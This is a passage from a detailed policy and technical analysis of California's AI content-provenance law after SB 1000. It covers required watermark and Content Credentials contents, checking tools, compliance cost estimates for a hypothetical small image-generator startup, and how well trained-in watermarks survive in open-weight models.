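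Becker first resisted a full exemption because dishonest developers might use it to avoid marking. His June version required each mark to state whether the system was mainly an assistive product. The final law exempts such systems for a little over two years, then imposes that requirement. In 2029, when someone speaks through an AI voice, listeners' software may be able to detect from the mark that the message came from an assistive device, which is close to the disclosure Disability Rights California wanted to prevent.

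Until then, the exemption depends on the words "designed to primarily function". A speech device built for people who have lost their voices qualifies, but a general voice-cloning service does not qualify just because 5% of its customers use it to replace a lost voice. The startup in the earlier example could perhaps build a separate version for people with speech disabilities and claim the exemption for that version alone, if it is different enough to count as its own system. Calling the general product assistive would be risky because the Act has a special $50,000 penalty for false claims of this kind.

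### How many developers are newly covered?

Neither privacy committee's analysis estimates how many developers the wider definition would add. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff expected "potential minor costs" for the Department of Justice to enforce the bill. They may have expected few lawsuits, so the cost estimate doesn't show how many providers they thought the bill would cover.

The number of companies the old rule covered is also uncertain. The engineer's guess of "maybe a dozen companies" could easily be several times too low, since companies in many countries offer image, video and voice generators, and Sora 2's first five days show how quickly a new product can grow. But even if the old rule covered a hundred companies, it would have left out most developers.

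For companies, the only available starting point is Alan Kyle's 2024 figure of at least 1,500 generative AI startups, which includes those that work only with text or build on other people's models. If between a fifth and a half of the 1,500 produced their own image, video or audio systems, that would be 300 to 750 companies. These shares are assumptions and the figure is two years old, but several hundred startups seems a reasonable rough estimate. That estimate leaves out university groups and older software companies that have added a voice or image feature. It may also leave out many foreign developers, whom the Act covers on the same terms as Californians.

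Individuals are harder to count and probably much more numerous. Public sites such as Hugging Face host very large numbers of modified image and audio models, many of them from people working alone. The number of models doesn't equal the number of covered providers, because one person may post fifty and many are copies. The newly covered individuals could plausibly number in the thousands. If courts decide that adapters count as GenAI systems, the total could be several times higher, because adapters are cheap to make and hobbyists publish a great many.

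## What must a newly covered developer build?

A newly covered developer whose system makes images, video or audio needs code that puts a hidden mark in the output (Business and Professions Code section 22757.3(a)) and a free public tool for checking the mark (section 22757.2). Instead of building the tool, the developer can send users to someone else's, but it may have trouble finding one that qualifies.

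### What the mark must convey

SB 1000 still requires each mark to convey four facts: who provides the system, which system and version it is, when it made or changed the content, and a unique identifier. The enacted text in CalMatters' collection adds a fifth: whether the system created or altered the content.

From January 1, 2029, the mark must also state whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. As before, the mark can either contain the required information or link to a permanent web page that does.

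SB 1000 changed "version number" to "version information", so a developer who updates a model every few days can probably use a date instead of a number. "A unique identifier" is vaguer, because the text does not specify what the identifier must identify. The natural reading is the individual picture or recording, so a developer who gave the same identifier to everything would be taking a risk.

The mark must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the developer's checking tool, and comply or work with widely recognized industry standards. Durability is the hardest of these to achieve. Senator Becker concedes, in his statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), that some marking methods can't yet withstand deliberate attacks, file compression or format conversion. Developers therefore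 depend heavily on the opening words of section 22757.3(a), which limit the entire marking duty to what is technically feasible.

A developer doesn't have to add a mark if its system makes only "minor modifications" to a file. These are changes to brightness, contrast or color; sharpening; saturating; file resizing; scaling; cropping; file format conversions; and "denoising and removal of background noise in audio".

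This list sorts edits by technique rather than effect, which lets a programmer apply it without judging what a picture means. But it includes edits that can change what a photograph seems to show, such as cropping the police out of a picture of a protest or changing the color of a flag. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy objected in June to leaving minor modifications out of the provenance record.

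An April version of the bill listed resampling as an exempt change, but the final law does not. An AI audio editor that converts a recording from 48,000 to 44,100 samples per second might therefore have to mark the result, unless a court treats the change as a file format conversion.

### Marking a picture with Content Credentials

The obvious way to make the mark is with Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Each credential is a signed record of where a file came from and what has happened to it.

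Suppose the company with the 40,000-user image app is called Delta Pictures and its generator is Delta Paint 2.1 (both names are invented). At 2:30 p.m. on December 1, 2026, a customer asks for a realistic picture of a Sacramento street under water. Delta's server could mark the picture in six steps, based on the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, and a guide for AI developers, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026):

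1. The server hides a watermark in the pixels, containing a short code such as 7F3K9. It does this first because any change to the picture after step 3 would break the hash.
2. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture. One states that Delta Paint 2.1 created the picture at 2:30 p.m. and classifies it as the output of a trained model.
3. It computes a hash of the file, which changes if even one byte does, and stores the hash as another assertion. The calculation skips the space reserved for the credential, which the server hasn't finished writing.
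4. It lists the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with Delta's private key, a secret number that only Delta holds. A certificate links the matching public key to Delta's name.
5. It asks an outside service for a time-stamp, which proves that the signature existed at that time.
6. It embeds the finished credential in the image file and saves a copy in an online database under the code 7F3K9.

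The standard does not require the watermark or the database copy, but both become important once people start sharing the picture.

The time-stamp is also optional, but a credential without one stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. If Delta marked pictures without time-stamps and its certificate lasted a year, the credential on every picture it marked that year would be invalid once the certificate expired. That would be hard to reconcile with a duty to make marks permanent.

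The facts that the Act requires could go in these places:

| Required fact | Place in the Content Credential |
|---|---|
| Provider's name | The signing certificate, if Delta signs in its own name; otherwise a custom field |
| System's name and version | The "softwareAgent" entry: Delta Paint, 2.1 |
| Time and date | The "when" entry: 2026-12-01T22:30:00Z, which is 2:30 p.m. in Sacramento |
| Unique identifier | The "instanceID" entry or a custom field |
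| Created or altered | "c2pa.created" for a new picture; "c2pa.opened" and then an edit for an altered one |
| Assistive technology, from 2029 | A custom field |

A credential can be valid under the standard without meeting the Act's requirements. For example, the specification makes the version number optional, and C2PA's sample entry for a generated image has no separate field for the company's name. A developer can start from a template like the one in the Content Authenticity Initiative's programming guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, but should check that the finished record contains every fact the Act requires.

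If the customer instead uploads a real photograph of a dry street and asks Delta Paint to add the water, the record begins with the opening of an existing file and lists the original photograph as an "ingredient". A second entry describes the edit, with its own time and software name. If the camera attached a credential to the photograph, Delta's server should copy it into the new record. The server can also note which part of the picture the AI changed, though the Act does not require this.

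Suppose a neighbor receives the original flood picture and opens it in a program that reads Content Credentials. The program recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the stored one. It then checks the assertions against the hashes in the claim, verifies the signature with Delta's public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's list of trusted authorities. If everything matches, the neighbor learns that Delta Paint 2.1 created the picture on December 1 and that nobody has changed the file since.

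Delta could also sign with a certificate from an issuer that isn't on C2PA's list. The program could still read the credential but would not treat the signer as trusted. The marking rules in section 22757.3(a) don't mention trusted issuers, so such a credential might still comply. But it would be less useful to the neighbor, because an impostor could make a similar certificate in Delta's name.

Even a trusted credential shows only that the holder of Delta's key signed these statements about this file, not that the statements are true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, concludes that people should not yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. The neighbor therefore has good reason to be careful, but this is less of a problem for Delta, because the Act requires marks that comply or work with recognized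 standards, not marks good enough to use as evidence in court.

### When someone crops or reposts the picture

A Content Credential can fail in two ways after the picture leaves Delta's app. The credential may disappear, because screenshots don't copy it and some platforms remove metadata from uploaded pictures. Or it may survive while the picture changes, so the hash no longer matches.

Cropping causes the second problem by design, because the hash depends on the file's exact bytes. Any crop or re-encoding (saving the picture again in compressed form) breaks the link, as WITNESS explained in its August letter to Becker. An editing program can repair the chain by writing a new credential that refers to the old one. But when WITNESS reviewed credentials in circulation on major platforms, it found that breaks with no new credential were among the most common ways provenance was lost.

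If someone uploads another company's marked picture to Delta's app and only crops it, the Act does not clearly require Delta to preserve or replace the mark. WITNESS proposed an amendment that would have required a provider's system to write an updated mark, linked to the original, whenever the system made a minor modification to marked content. Legislators did not adopt it.

Delta has less freedom with its own pictures. If a customer generates the flood picture and then crops it in the app, the result is still an image that Delta Paint created. The safer reading is that the cropped version needs a working mark too.

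The watermark from step 1 is the backup for these cases. A small crop or a screenshot may leave enough of the pattern for software to recover the code 7F3K9 and find the saved credential in Delta's database. The software can then show that the picture came from one that Delta Paint made, but not that it is unchanged, because the hash still won't match the new file.

A *fingerprint* is another way to find the saved credential. Unlike hashes, the fingerprints of near-identical pictures are similar, so a program can compute one from a cropped copy and search the database for a match. Nothing has to be hidden in the picture, which makes a fingerprint a useful backup. But it probably couldn't satisfy the Act on its own, because the provider must "include" the disclosure in the content. Fingerprints also aren't unique, so a search could find the wrong picture.

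OpenAI puts both Content Credentials metadata and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the images that ChatGPT generates. According to OpenAI's documentation, metadata carries more detail but is easy to lose, while a watermark may survive screenshots and light cropping. Heavy cropping or compression can still make the watermark undetectable.

A developer that relies on metadata alone would struggle to call its marks "extraordinarily difficult to remove", since anyone can remove them with a screenshot. C2PA acknowledges this weakness in its explainer and recommends watermarks and fingerprints to address it. A newly covered developer should therefore plan to use both metadata and a watermark.

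The developer's best counterargument is that a robust watermark isn't technically feasible for a small team. The Act does not specify whether feasibility depends on the state of the technology or on the particular developer's abilities. OpenAI's practice shows that the combination is feasible for a large company. C2PA keeps a list of watermarking and fingerprinting methods that work with its standard, which makes it harder for a small company to argue that it had no options. Developers who release their models for download have a stronger case, because their users can delete the marking code.

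### The checking tool

Section 22757.2 specifies the tool fairly precisely. OpenAI's public checking page and its Content Provenance API, which lets other programs run the same check, are useful comparisons because OpenAI's documentation covers most of the criteria.

| Requirement | OpenAI's tool, according to its documentation |
|---|---|
| Free to users | Yes; the API is currently free within usage limits |
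| Open to the public, with reasonable limits for security or against misuse | Yes |
| Assesses images, video and audio from the provider's system | Images and audio, but not video; OpenAI has discontinued its video app, Sora |
| Shows any system provenance data it detects | Reports whether it found an OpenAI signal |
| Withholds personal information unless the person consents | The signals contain no details about the user or the prompt |
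| Accepts an uploaded file or a web address | Accepts uploads |
| Works without a visit to the provider's website | Yes, through the API |
| Uses personal information only as strictly necessary | Does not store uploaded content unless the law requires it, or train models on it |
| Collects feedback and uses it to improve the tool | No feedback process described |

The Act requires the tool to output "any system provenance data" it detects, so if Delta's tool finds the version number and time of creation in a file, it should display them. Reporting only that a picture has an OpenAI signal may not be enough.

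The tool must allow a user "to upload content or provide a uniform resource locator (URL)". This could mean that the developer may offer either option or that it must offer both. Offering both is safe, but fetching files from URLs that strangers supply creates extra security work for a small developer.

The tool may show personal information only if the person it concerns has expressly agreed to put it in the file, after a notice that the tool may display it and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation. Delta could avoid most of these requirements by leaving customers' names, email addresses and prompts out of its credentials. Delta also can't keep a file that someone uploads for checking just because it might help train its next model.

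Morrison Foerster noted that SB 1000 also lets providers limit access to prevent malicious use. This could help stop someone from repeatedly editing a marked picture and checking it with the detection tool until the mark is no longer detected. Limiting the number of checks per hour would probably be reasonable. Requiring every user to open an account would be riskier, because providers are allowed to ask only for personal information that is strictly necessary.

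Large companies have struggled to provide the detection tools the Act requires. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test that Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran with WITNESS after the Act took effect in August. The test covered 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Compliance Week, seven had no dedicated public tool, and only one of the others had a tool that identified all the images its own generator had made. The failures don't show whether the generators left out the marks or the tools missed them. But if companies with large engineering teams had these problems, a four-person startup will probably need more than an afternoon to get the tool right.

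### Using someone else's tool

Section 22757.2(e) lets a developer direct users to a third party's tool instead. That tool must comply with section 22757.2 and be compatible with the marks in the developer's content. The developer must also make it "clearly and conspicuously accessible" through its system's user interface. Delta would therefore need something like a visible "Check a picture" button in its app, not a link in its terms of service.

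OpenAI's tool wouldn't work for Delta, because it looks only for signals associated with OpenAI. Delta needs a tool that reads the open standard.

Adobe offers one. According to Maginative's *Cloudflare Adds Content Credentials to Track Image Authenticity*, people can check Content Credentials with Adobe's Content Authenticity web tool or its Chrome extension. The tool is compatible with the metadata half of Delta's marks, but it probably wouldn't recognize Delta's watermark unless Adobe supported that particular method, so it could miss a screenshot that Delta's own tool would catch. The extension may let people check a picture without visiting a website, but the Act mentions a programming interface. Delta would have to confirm with Adobe that such an interface exists and that Adobe's handling of uploaded files and feedback meets the Act's rules.

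The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, has a similar tool called the Origin Verifier. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* shows the tool reading a file from the German broadcaster WDR. The page also lists an image from the Canadian broadcaster CBC whose older certificate does not validate. All the examples are from news publishers, so Delta would need to test whether the verifier accepts its certificate. Delta would also need to answer the same questions about privacy, feedback and a programming interface.

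Neither tool is a safe choice until its operator confirms these points. Relying on a third party also carries a continuing risk. If Adobe dropped its programming interface or started charging, every small developer relying on the tool could fall out of compliance that day.

A shared tool built for the Act would solve much of this. One nonprofit or trade group could run a tool that reads Content Credentials and a few common watermarks, and hundreds of small developers could link to it. C2PA licenses its specifications without royalties and permits open-source implementations, so the main obstacle is probably finding someone to run the service. Until someone does, a careful developer would set up its own tool with open-source software.

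### Gaps in the drafting

If marking a certain kind of audio is technically impossible, section 22757.3(a) excuses the developer from marking it. Section 22757.2 has no such exception, so the developer must still provide a tool that lets people assess whether its system made the audio. Read literally, that would require the kind of general AI detector that legislators heard in 2024 was unreliable. A court would more likely decide that the tool only has to find the marks that section 22757.3 requires.

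SB 1000 also deleted the definition of "latent" but kept the term "latent disclosure". This probably makes little difference, because "latent" ordinarily means "hidden". A developer would be unlikely to win by arguing that a visible "AI-generated" label on every picture was a latent disclosure, since the label would also lack most of the required facts.

The requirement to state "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content" is less clear. It could mean that the mark must show which of the two happened, or only that one of them did. An earlier version of the bill referred to whether content "is generated or modified by artificial intelligence", which fits the looser reading slightly better. According to OpenAI's documentation, a provenance signal alone does not show whether its tools generated or edited something, so a watermark without further details might meet only the looser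 reading. Content Credentials have separate entries for creating and editing, so developers who use them can meet either reading with almost no extra effort.

The law also has two tests for technical standards. A mark must comply or work with "widely recognized industry standards", but the tool only has to display provenance data whose format fits specifications "adopted by an established standards-setting body". A company's own watermark might be well known enough to pass the first test but fail the second, so the tool wouldn't have to show it. This matters most for audio, because OpenAI marks its audio only with SynthID. A voice-cloning startup that did the same would be less certain of complying than one that also attached Content Credentials.

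The Act's rules on names may conflict when the provider is an individual. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned image model is probably the covered provider, so every picture the model generates has to contain the hobbyist's name. The Act does not specify whether a username is enough. A checking tool may not show personal information without the consent of "the user to whom the personal information pertains", so on a literal reading it might have to hide the provider's name from anyone who checks the picture. The hobbyist can fix this by consenting, but legislators don't seem to have considered providers who are private individuals.

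The third-party option may also excuse more than legislators intended. A developer that directs users to a qualifying tool satisfies "the requirements of this section". That section also includes the rule against demanding unnecessary personal information before someone can use the generator. Delta could argue that adding a link to Adobe's tool frees it to require a phone number from every customer. A court would probably reject this argument, because the rule protects people who use the generator and is unrelated to who runs the checking tool.

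The option is also hard to apply to a product with no user interface, such as an image generator that customers reach only through their own software. A prominent link in the product's documentation is the closest substitute, but the Act does not specify whether that is enough.

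## What does compliance cost a small company?

A three-person company with its own image app would probably spend $15,000 to $94,000 on compliance in the first year and $3,000 to $29,000 in each later year. These ranges are wide because they depend mostly on assumptions about working hours and prices.

The bill's record contains no official estimate of small firms' costs to support Senator Becker's claim that marking is cheap. The fiscal analyses covered only the state's costs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff reported in April 2026 that the Department of Justice expected no significant cost. The Department of Technology expected only minor costs, partly because it would not be a covered provider.

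### A budget for Delta Pictures

Suppose Delta Pictures, the invented company with 40,000 monthly users, has three employees and runs its own model on rented servers. If each user makes ten pictures a month, Delta has to mark 4.8 million pictures a year. The budget uses assumed rates of $100 an hour for a programmer and $500 an hour for a lawyer.

The basic software is free. Developers don't have to join C2PA to use its standard, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, and the Content Authenticity Initiative offers open-source signing tools.

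Getting a trusted certificate takes more work because authorities on C2PA's trust list can issue certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's conformance program. SSL.com, one of these authorities, describes the steps in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. The applicant signs a legal agreement, demonstrates that its product writes correct credentials, and documents how it creates and protects its signing key. SSL.com then checks the company's legal registration, which could be an obstacle for a hobbyist without a registered business. In the program's first phase, applicants vouched for their own compliance because audits would have been too complex, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Vouching for themselves probably keeps applicants' costs down, but they still have to write the documents.

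Each certificate authority sets its own prices, according to C2PA's FAQs, which list no fee for the program itself. The low budget therefore includes no program fee. The high budget uses $3,500 as a stand-in, which is the non-member price for certifying login software in the OpenID Foundation's *Self-Certification Fee Schedule*.

SSL.com gives conforming products a free one-year certificate at the lower of the program's two security levels. Its chief executive, Grove, argues in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that expensive certificates would shut out small teams. The high budget uses $3,800 as a stand-in for the price of a certificate. That is the price in Entrust's *Signing Automation Service* for a document-signing certificate, which would not work for Content Credentials.

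Time-stamps could cost more than the certificate. SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* lists 2,500 free time-stamps a year, although Grove and the company's guide both give 10,000. Delta makes about 13,000 pictures a day, so even the larger allowance would run out in less than a day. The budget assumes a bulk price of 0.01 to 0.1 cents per time-stamp. At one cent each, Delta would pay $48,000 a year, more than all its other yearly costs combined.

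| One-time cost | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing libraries | $0 | $0 | Open-source software |
| Code for signing and watermarking | $6,000 | $24,000 | Assumed: 60 to 240 hours |
| Conformance application | $3,000 | $10,000 | Assumed: 30 to 100 hours |
| Conformance fee | $0 | $3,500 | No fee listed; OpenID price as a stand-in |
| Checking tool | $1,000 | $12,000 | Assumed: 10 hours to link to another tool, 120 to build one |
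| Legal advice | $2,000 | $15,000 | Assumed: 4 to 30 hours |
| **Total** | **$12,000** | **$64,500** | |

| Yearly cost | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing certificate | $0 | $3,800 | SSL.com's free offer; Entrust price as a stand-in |
| Time-stamps | $480 | $4,800 | Assumed price per time-stamp |
| Key storage | $100 | $1,000 | Assumed price of a cloud service |
| Watermarking software | $0 | $3,000 | Assumed: open-source or licensed |
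| Processing and storage | $200 | $2,700 | Assumed: see below |
| Running the checking tool | $0 | $1,000 | Assumed; nothing if someone else runs it |
| Maintenance | $2,000 | $10,000 | Assumed: 20 to 100 hours |
| Legal updates | $500 | $3,000 | Assumed: 1 to 6 hours |
| **Total** | **$3,280** | **$29,300** | |

The first year includes both tables, so it costs $15,280 in the low case and $93,800 in the high one.

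Processing is cheap unless the watermark needs a graphics processor. The low figure is based on one second of ordinary server time per picture, at 10 cents an hour, and the high figure on two seconds on a graphics processor, at $1 an hour. Storage also costs little. According to C2PA's FAQs, a typical credential is kilobytes in size. If each takes up 20 kilobytes, a year's worth would fill 96 gigabytes and cost about $29 a year to store, at 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month. Delta has to keep old credentials as new ones accumulate, but even ten years' worth would cost less than $300 a year.

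Maintenance is easier to overlook. *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) lists renewing certificates, protecting keys, monitoring the service, and keeping up with changes to the standard. Shanley's company, DigiCert, sells a service that does this work, so it benefits if developers think the work is hard. The tasks are real, but a company with one product and one file format should need far fewer hours for them than a large publisher.

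Most of the low budget is staff time. Delta's employees would spend 120 hours on compliance in the first year, or three weeks for one person, and the company would pay outsiders about $3,300. In the high case, the work would take 560 hours, or 14 weeks for one of Delta's three employees. An AI coding agent could probably write much of the signing code and bring the hours closer to the low case. It would be less help with the legal agreement or with interpreting the Act.

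The low case also depends on finding a third-party checking tool that qualifies. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends a free public site, verify.contentauthenticity.org, and encourages publishers to link to it or embed it in their pages. As with Adobe's and IPTC's tools, Delta would first have to confirm that the site meets the Act's criteria. If it doesn't, and Delta has to build and run its own tool at the high-case prices, the low-case first-year total rises to about $27,000.

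Delta could save $3,000 to $13,500 by skipping the conformance program and signing with a certificate from outside the trust list, but it would risk a court finding those credentials inadequate.

### The cost per user

Most of these costs are the same however many people use the app. If a company with 10 million users paid exactly the same first-year bill, its cost per user would be 250 times lower:

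| First-year cost per monthly user | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 users | 38 cents | $2.35 |
| 10,000,000 users | 0.15 cents | 0.94 cents |

This comparison exaggerates the gap because the costs of time-stamps, processing and storage grow with the number of pictures. If these costs rise in proportion to users and everything else stays the same, the larger company pays about 2 cents per user in the low case and 20 cents in the high case. Delta then pays between 12 and 21 times as much per user, not 250 times. A real company of that size would probably negotiate better prices, but it would also have more products to support and spend more on lawyers.

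If 3% of Delta's users pay $8 a month, it earns $115,200 a year. Compliance would take 13% of the first year's revenue under the low budget and 81% under the high budget. Delta could instead block visitors from California. If a tenth of its revenue comes from there, blocking them would cost about $11,500 a year. That is more than the low budget's yearly cost after the first year, but much less than the high budget's. A company that expects costs near the top of the range would therefore have a financial reason to stop serving California.

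### Estimates for similar laws

Published estimates for other laws provide only a rough check on these figures. In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the high-risk rules require work such as risk management and technical documentation, not marking images. European legislators added the duty to mark generated content, the closest equivalent to California's rule, after the assessment, so the assessment includes no estimate of its cost.

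A 2019 forecast for California's consumer privacy law offers a closer comparison in size. Economists working for the state Attorney General's office estimated that firms with fewer than 20 employees would spend about $50,000 on initial compliance, and firms with more than 500 employees about $2 million. The small-firm figure is near the middle of Delta's first-year range. The forecast also shows a similar disadvantage for small firms. At a three-person company, $50,000 is almost $17,000 per employee, while $2 million is $4,000 per employee at a company with 500. However, these were forecasts, not measured costs, and privacy compliance often means tracing personal data through an entire business, while Delta only has to change one product.

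### How SB 1000 changed the bill

The old user threshold exempted Delta, so SB 1000 raised its cost of complying with the Act from nothing to the amounts above. Some of the bill's changes to the Act's duties make that cost lower than it would have been if legislators had only removed the threshold.

Using someone else's checking tool saves the most. In the high case, it would cut the cost of the tool from $12,000 to $1,000 and save another $1,000 a year. Dropping the visible-label option might save 10 to 40 hours of design and testing, or $1,000 to $4,000. In a letter quoted by the Senate privacy committee, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy noted that Washington's Legislature had adopted a similar law that keeps visible labels. A company covered by both states' laws would still have to build that option.

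The stricter technical rules raise the cost. If Delta could choose any marking method, it might use a simple watermark that only its own tool could read. Because marks must comply or work with recognized standards, Delta will probably also need Content Credentials. These add some of the signing code, the certificate and the time-stamps, as well as the conformance program if Delta wants trusted credentials.

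These costs are harder to manage because SB 1000 takes effect immediately. With a year's notice, Delta could have fitted the work around other projects and waited for cheaper shared tools. Instead, it has to take programmers off other work, hire help, or block users in California until the marks are ready.

Even a company that acts quickly may have to wait for a trusted certificate. In its guidance, C2PA warned of a queue for its conformance program in July 2026. Between June 4, 2025 and May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. At that pace, about three companies a month, those 120 would take more than three years. The wait should be shorter than that, because the program was new and C2PA expects many more products to pass. But SB 1000 may lead several hundred more startups to apply. C2PA's older interim trust list is no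 longer a good way to avoid the wait, because checking tools have not had to accept it since January 1, 2026.

### When another company already marks the pictures

The birthday-card app from earlier, which sends its customers' requests to a large company's model, probably isn't a covered provider. If the large company marks its pictures as OpenAI marks ChatGPT's images, each one arrives with a Content Credential and a watermark. Even if the app's owners want to preserve these marks as a precaution, they have little to do beyond making sure the app doesn't accidentally remove them.

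Shrinking a picture for the web or adding a decorative border can remove the credential or break its hash. The simplest solution is to give customers the original file as well as the decorated card. Testing this and adding a link to the large company's checking tool might take 10 to 20 hours, or $1,000 to $2,000. If the sellers want the decorated card to have a working credential too, their software has to sign a new one that refers to the original, and they would then have many of the same signing costs as Delta.

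A company has more work to do if it trains a cloud provider's model further and lets the cloud provider run it. The company has probably created a new system and become a covered provider, but the mark that the cloud service adds automatically may name only the cloud provider and its original model. The company would need to ask whether the service can include the company's name and its system's name and version, or add a second credential itself. It would also need to check that the cloud provider's detection tool recognizes pictures from the customized model.

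A company can also pay for signing alone. DigiCert's Content Trust Manager adds a signed credential to a finished picture sent through its API. DigiCert handles the certificate, the keys and conformance. SSL.com offers a similar service. Delta would still need a watermark and a checking tool. It would also have to confirm that the service records every fact the Act requires, because the signing certificate identifies the application or service that signs the picture, which may not be the covered provider.

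Neither company publishes a price with its description of the service, but the budget suggests what Delta could afford. In the high case, Delta spends $9,600 a year on its certificate, time-stamps and key storage, or 0.2 cents per picture. A signing service that charged less would save Delta money even before counting the hours Delta would no longer spend on conformance and maintenance. At one cent per picture, the service would cost $48,000 a year, and Delta would do better to sign the pictures itself.

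## Can a downloadable model comply, and may websites host it?

A downloadable model can probably comply if it carries the best mark that was technically possible when its developer released it. No court has ruled on this, and some facts the Act requires don't fit into model weights. Websites may host such models, but from January 1, 2027 they may not knowingly offer ones that lack the required marks.

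### Who controls the mark

Delta Pictures runs its generator on rented servers, so every picture passes through its marking code before a customer sees it. If Delta instead posted the weights of Delta Paint for anyone to download, a customer could make the flood picture on a home computer and change the marking code there. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, describe this kind of code as giving weak or no security in open releases, because users can leave out the marking step.

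Content Credentials pose a further problem because someone has to sign them. Delta can't put its private key in the download, since anyone could then sign pictures in Delta's name. The software could request each signature from Delta's server, but then the model wouldn't work offline, and people who chose it for privacy would have to contact Delta every time they made a picture. Delta could also ship code that writes unsigned metadata, which would convey every required fact but could be changed by anyone.

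In its August letter, WITNESS wrote that provenance information already disappears mainly at this later stage, not when a provider's own system generates the content.

### Training a watermark into the model

A developer can also change the model so that its ordinary output contains a watermark, which leaves no separate marking step to skip. Many image generators have two parts. The first produces a compressed version of the picture, and the second, the *decoder*, turns it into pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, gives Stable Signature as the main example of a watermark trained into the model. Stable Signature's developers retrained the decoder until a matching detector could read a chosen string of bits in every picture.

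Rebuffi and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a system called DistSeal that can mark either part. To mark the first part, they followed four steps:

1. They trained two small networks together. One hides a 64-bit message in the compressed picture, and the other reads the message from the finished picture, even after someone has edited it.
2. They used the first network to put the same message into all the model's training pictures.
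3. They continued training the model on these marked pictures until it produced the mark unaided.
4. They generated 50,000 new pictures and measured how well the second network could read the message.

The message is fixed when the developer releases the model, so every picture contains the same 64 bits. That is only eight characters of ordinary text, too short for most web addresses, but a checking tool could use it as a code that stands for a page about the model. Such a mark can convey only some of what the Act requires:

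| Required fact | Watermark in the weights | Code shipped with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | Yes, through the linked page | Yes |
| System's name and version | Yes, through the linked page | Yes |
| Time and date | No | Yes, from the user's clock |
| Unique identifier | For the model, but not for each picture | Yes |
| Created or altered | Only that one or the other happened | Yes |

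The mark that is harder to remove therefore carries less information. A careful developer would use both marks. Pictures from the model as released would then be completely marked, and a tool could still trace pictures to the model if someone removed the marking code.

### How well trained-in watermarks last

Rebuffi and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, and an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece. They measured *bit accuracy*, the share of the message's bits that the detector reads correctly, which would be about 50% if it guessed.

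| Marked part | No edits | JPEG compression | Crops, rotations and similar | Compression, crop and darkening together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, first part | 99.5% | 98.9% | 91.3% | 83.4% |
| Diffusion model, decoder | 99.99% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Autoregressive model, first part | 94.9% | 93.9% | 85.7% | 77.3% |
| Autoregressive model, decoder | 99.1% | 96.4% | 90.0% | 69.8% |

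A conventional watermark, which software adds to the pixels after generation, did better in the hardest test, scoring 97.3% on the diffusion model's pictures. This type of watermark survives editing best, but it is also the easiest for a person running the model to leave out.

Fine-tuning was a more serious problem. The researchers further trained the marked models on 50 unmarked pictures of a single category. With gentle training, bit accuracy fell to 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the autoregressive one. With more aggressive training, it fell to 70% and 65%. The hobbyist with 200 watercolor scans would do something similar, so people may badly weaken a mark without meaning to.

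A mark that scores 70% can still be useful. The detector reads about 45 of the 64 bits correctly, and if unmarked pictures produce random bits, only about one in 1,300 would match that well by chance. That may be good enough for someone checking a single suspicious picture, but a social network checking 10 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag almost 8,000 of them. A shared tool that compared each picture with the codes of 1,000 developers would do even worse, because more than half of all unmarked pictures would match at least one code.

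Marking the decoder avoids this problem because this kind of fine-tuning doesn't change the decoder. But the mark disappears if someone replaces the decoder with an unmarked one. This is a weakness for hobbyists who adapt older models, since the original decoders are often already public.

Other results are more encouraging, although they test easier conditions. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) describes an image model whose watermark stayed above 98% bit accuracy after the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each, a common way to fit a model onto a home computer. *LoRA-Key* (2026) puts the watermark in an adapter and reports that it still worked on three public models that others had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4. This probably shows that one adapter can mark many related models, but it doesn't show that the mark would survive further training. A ready-made adapter could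 still help hobbyists, who could merge it into their weights before posting them.

Research on text models has produced results similar to Meta's fine-tuning tests, though the Act doesn't require marks in text. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that fine-tuning the model weakened every watermark it tested. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a mark designed specifically to resist fine-tuning. With the detector set to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake, it caught 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning but only 37% after 1,500. The best earlier method caught 48% and 23%, respectively.

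These experiments don't cover speech or music, so they provide little evidence about what a voice-cloning developer could achieve. Rebuffi and colleagues left video for future work.

### Does the feasibility clause excuse open-weight models?

Section 22757.3(a) requires marks "to the extent it is technically feasible". Nobody knows how to make a mark that someone who has the weights would find extraordinarily difficult to remove. The clause could mean that developers of open-weight models don't have to mark the models' output at all, or that they must add the best mark available when they release the model.

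According to the enacted text in CalMatters' collection, a provider must include "a latent disclosure that meets all of the following criteria", and durability is one of the criteria. If no possible mark meets all of them, then arguably the provider is fully excused from including one.

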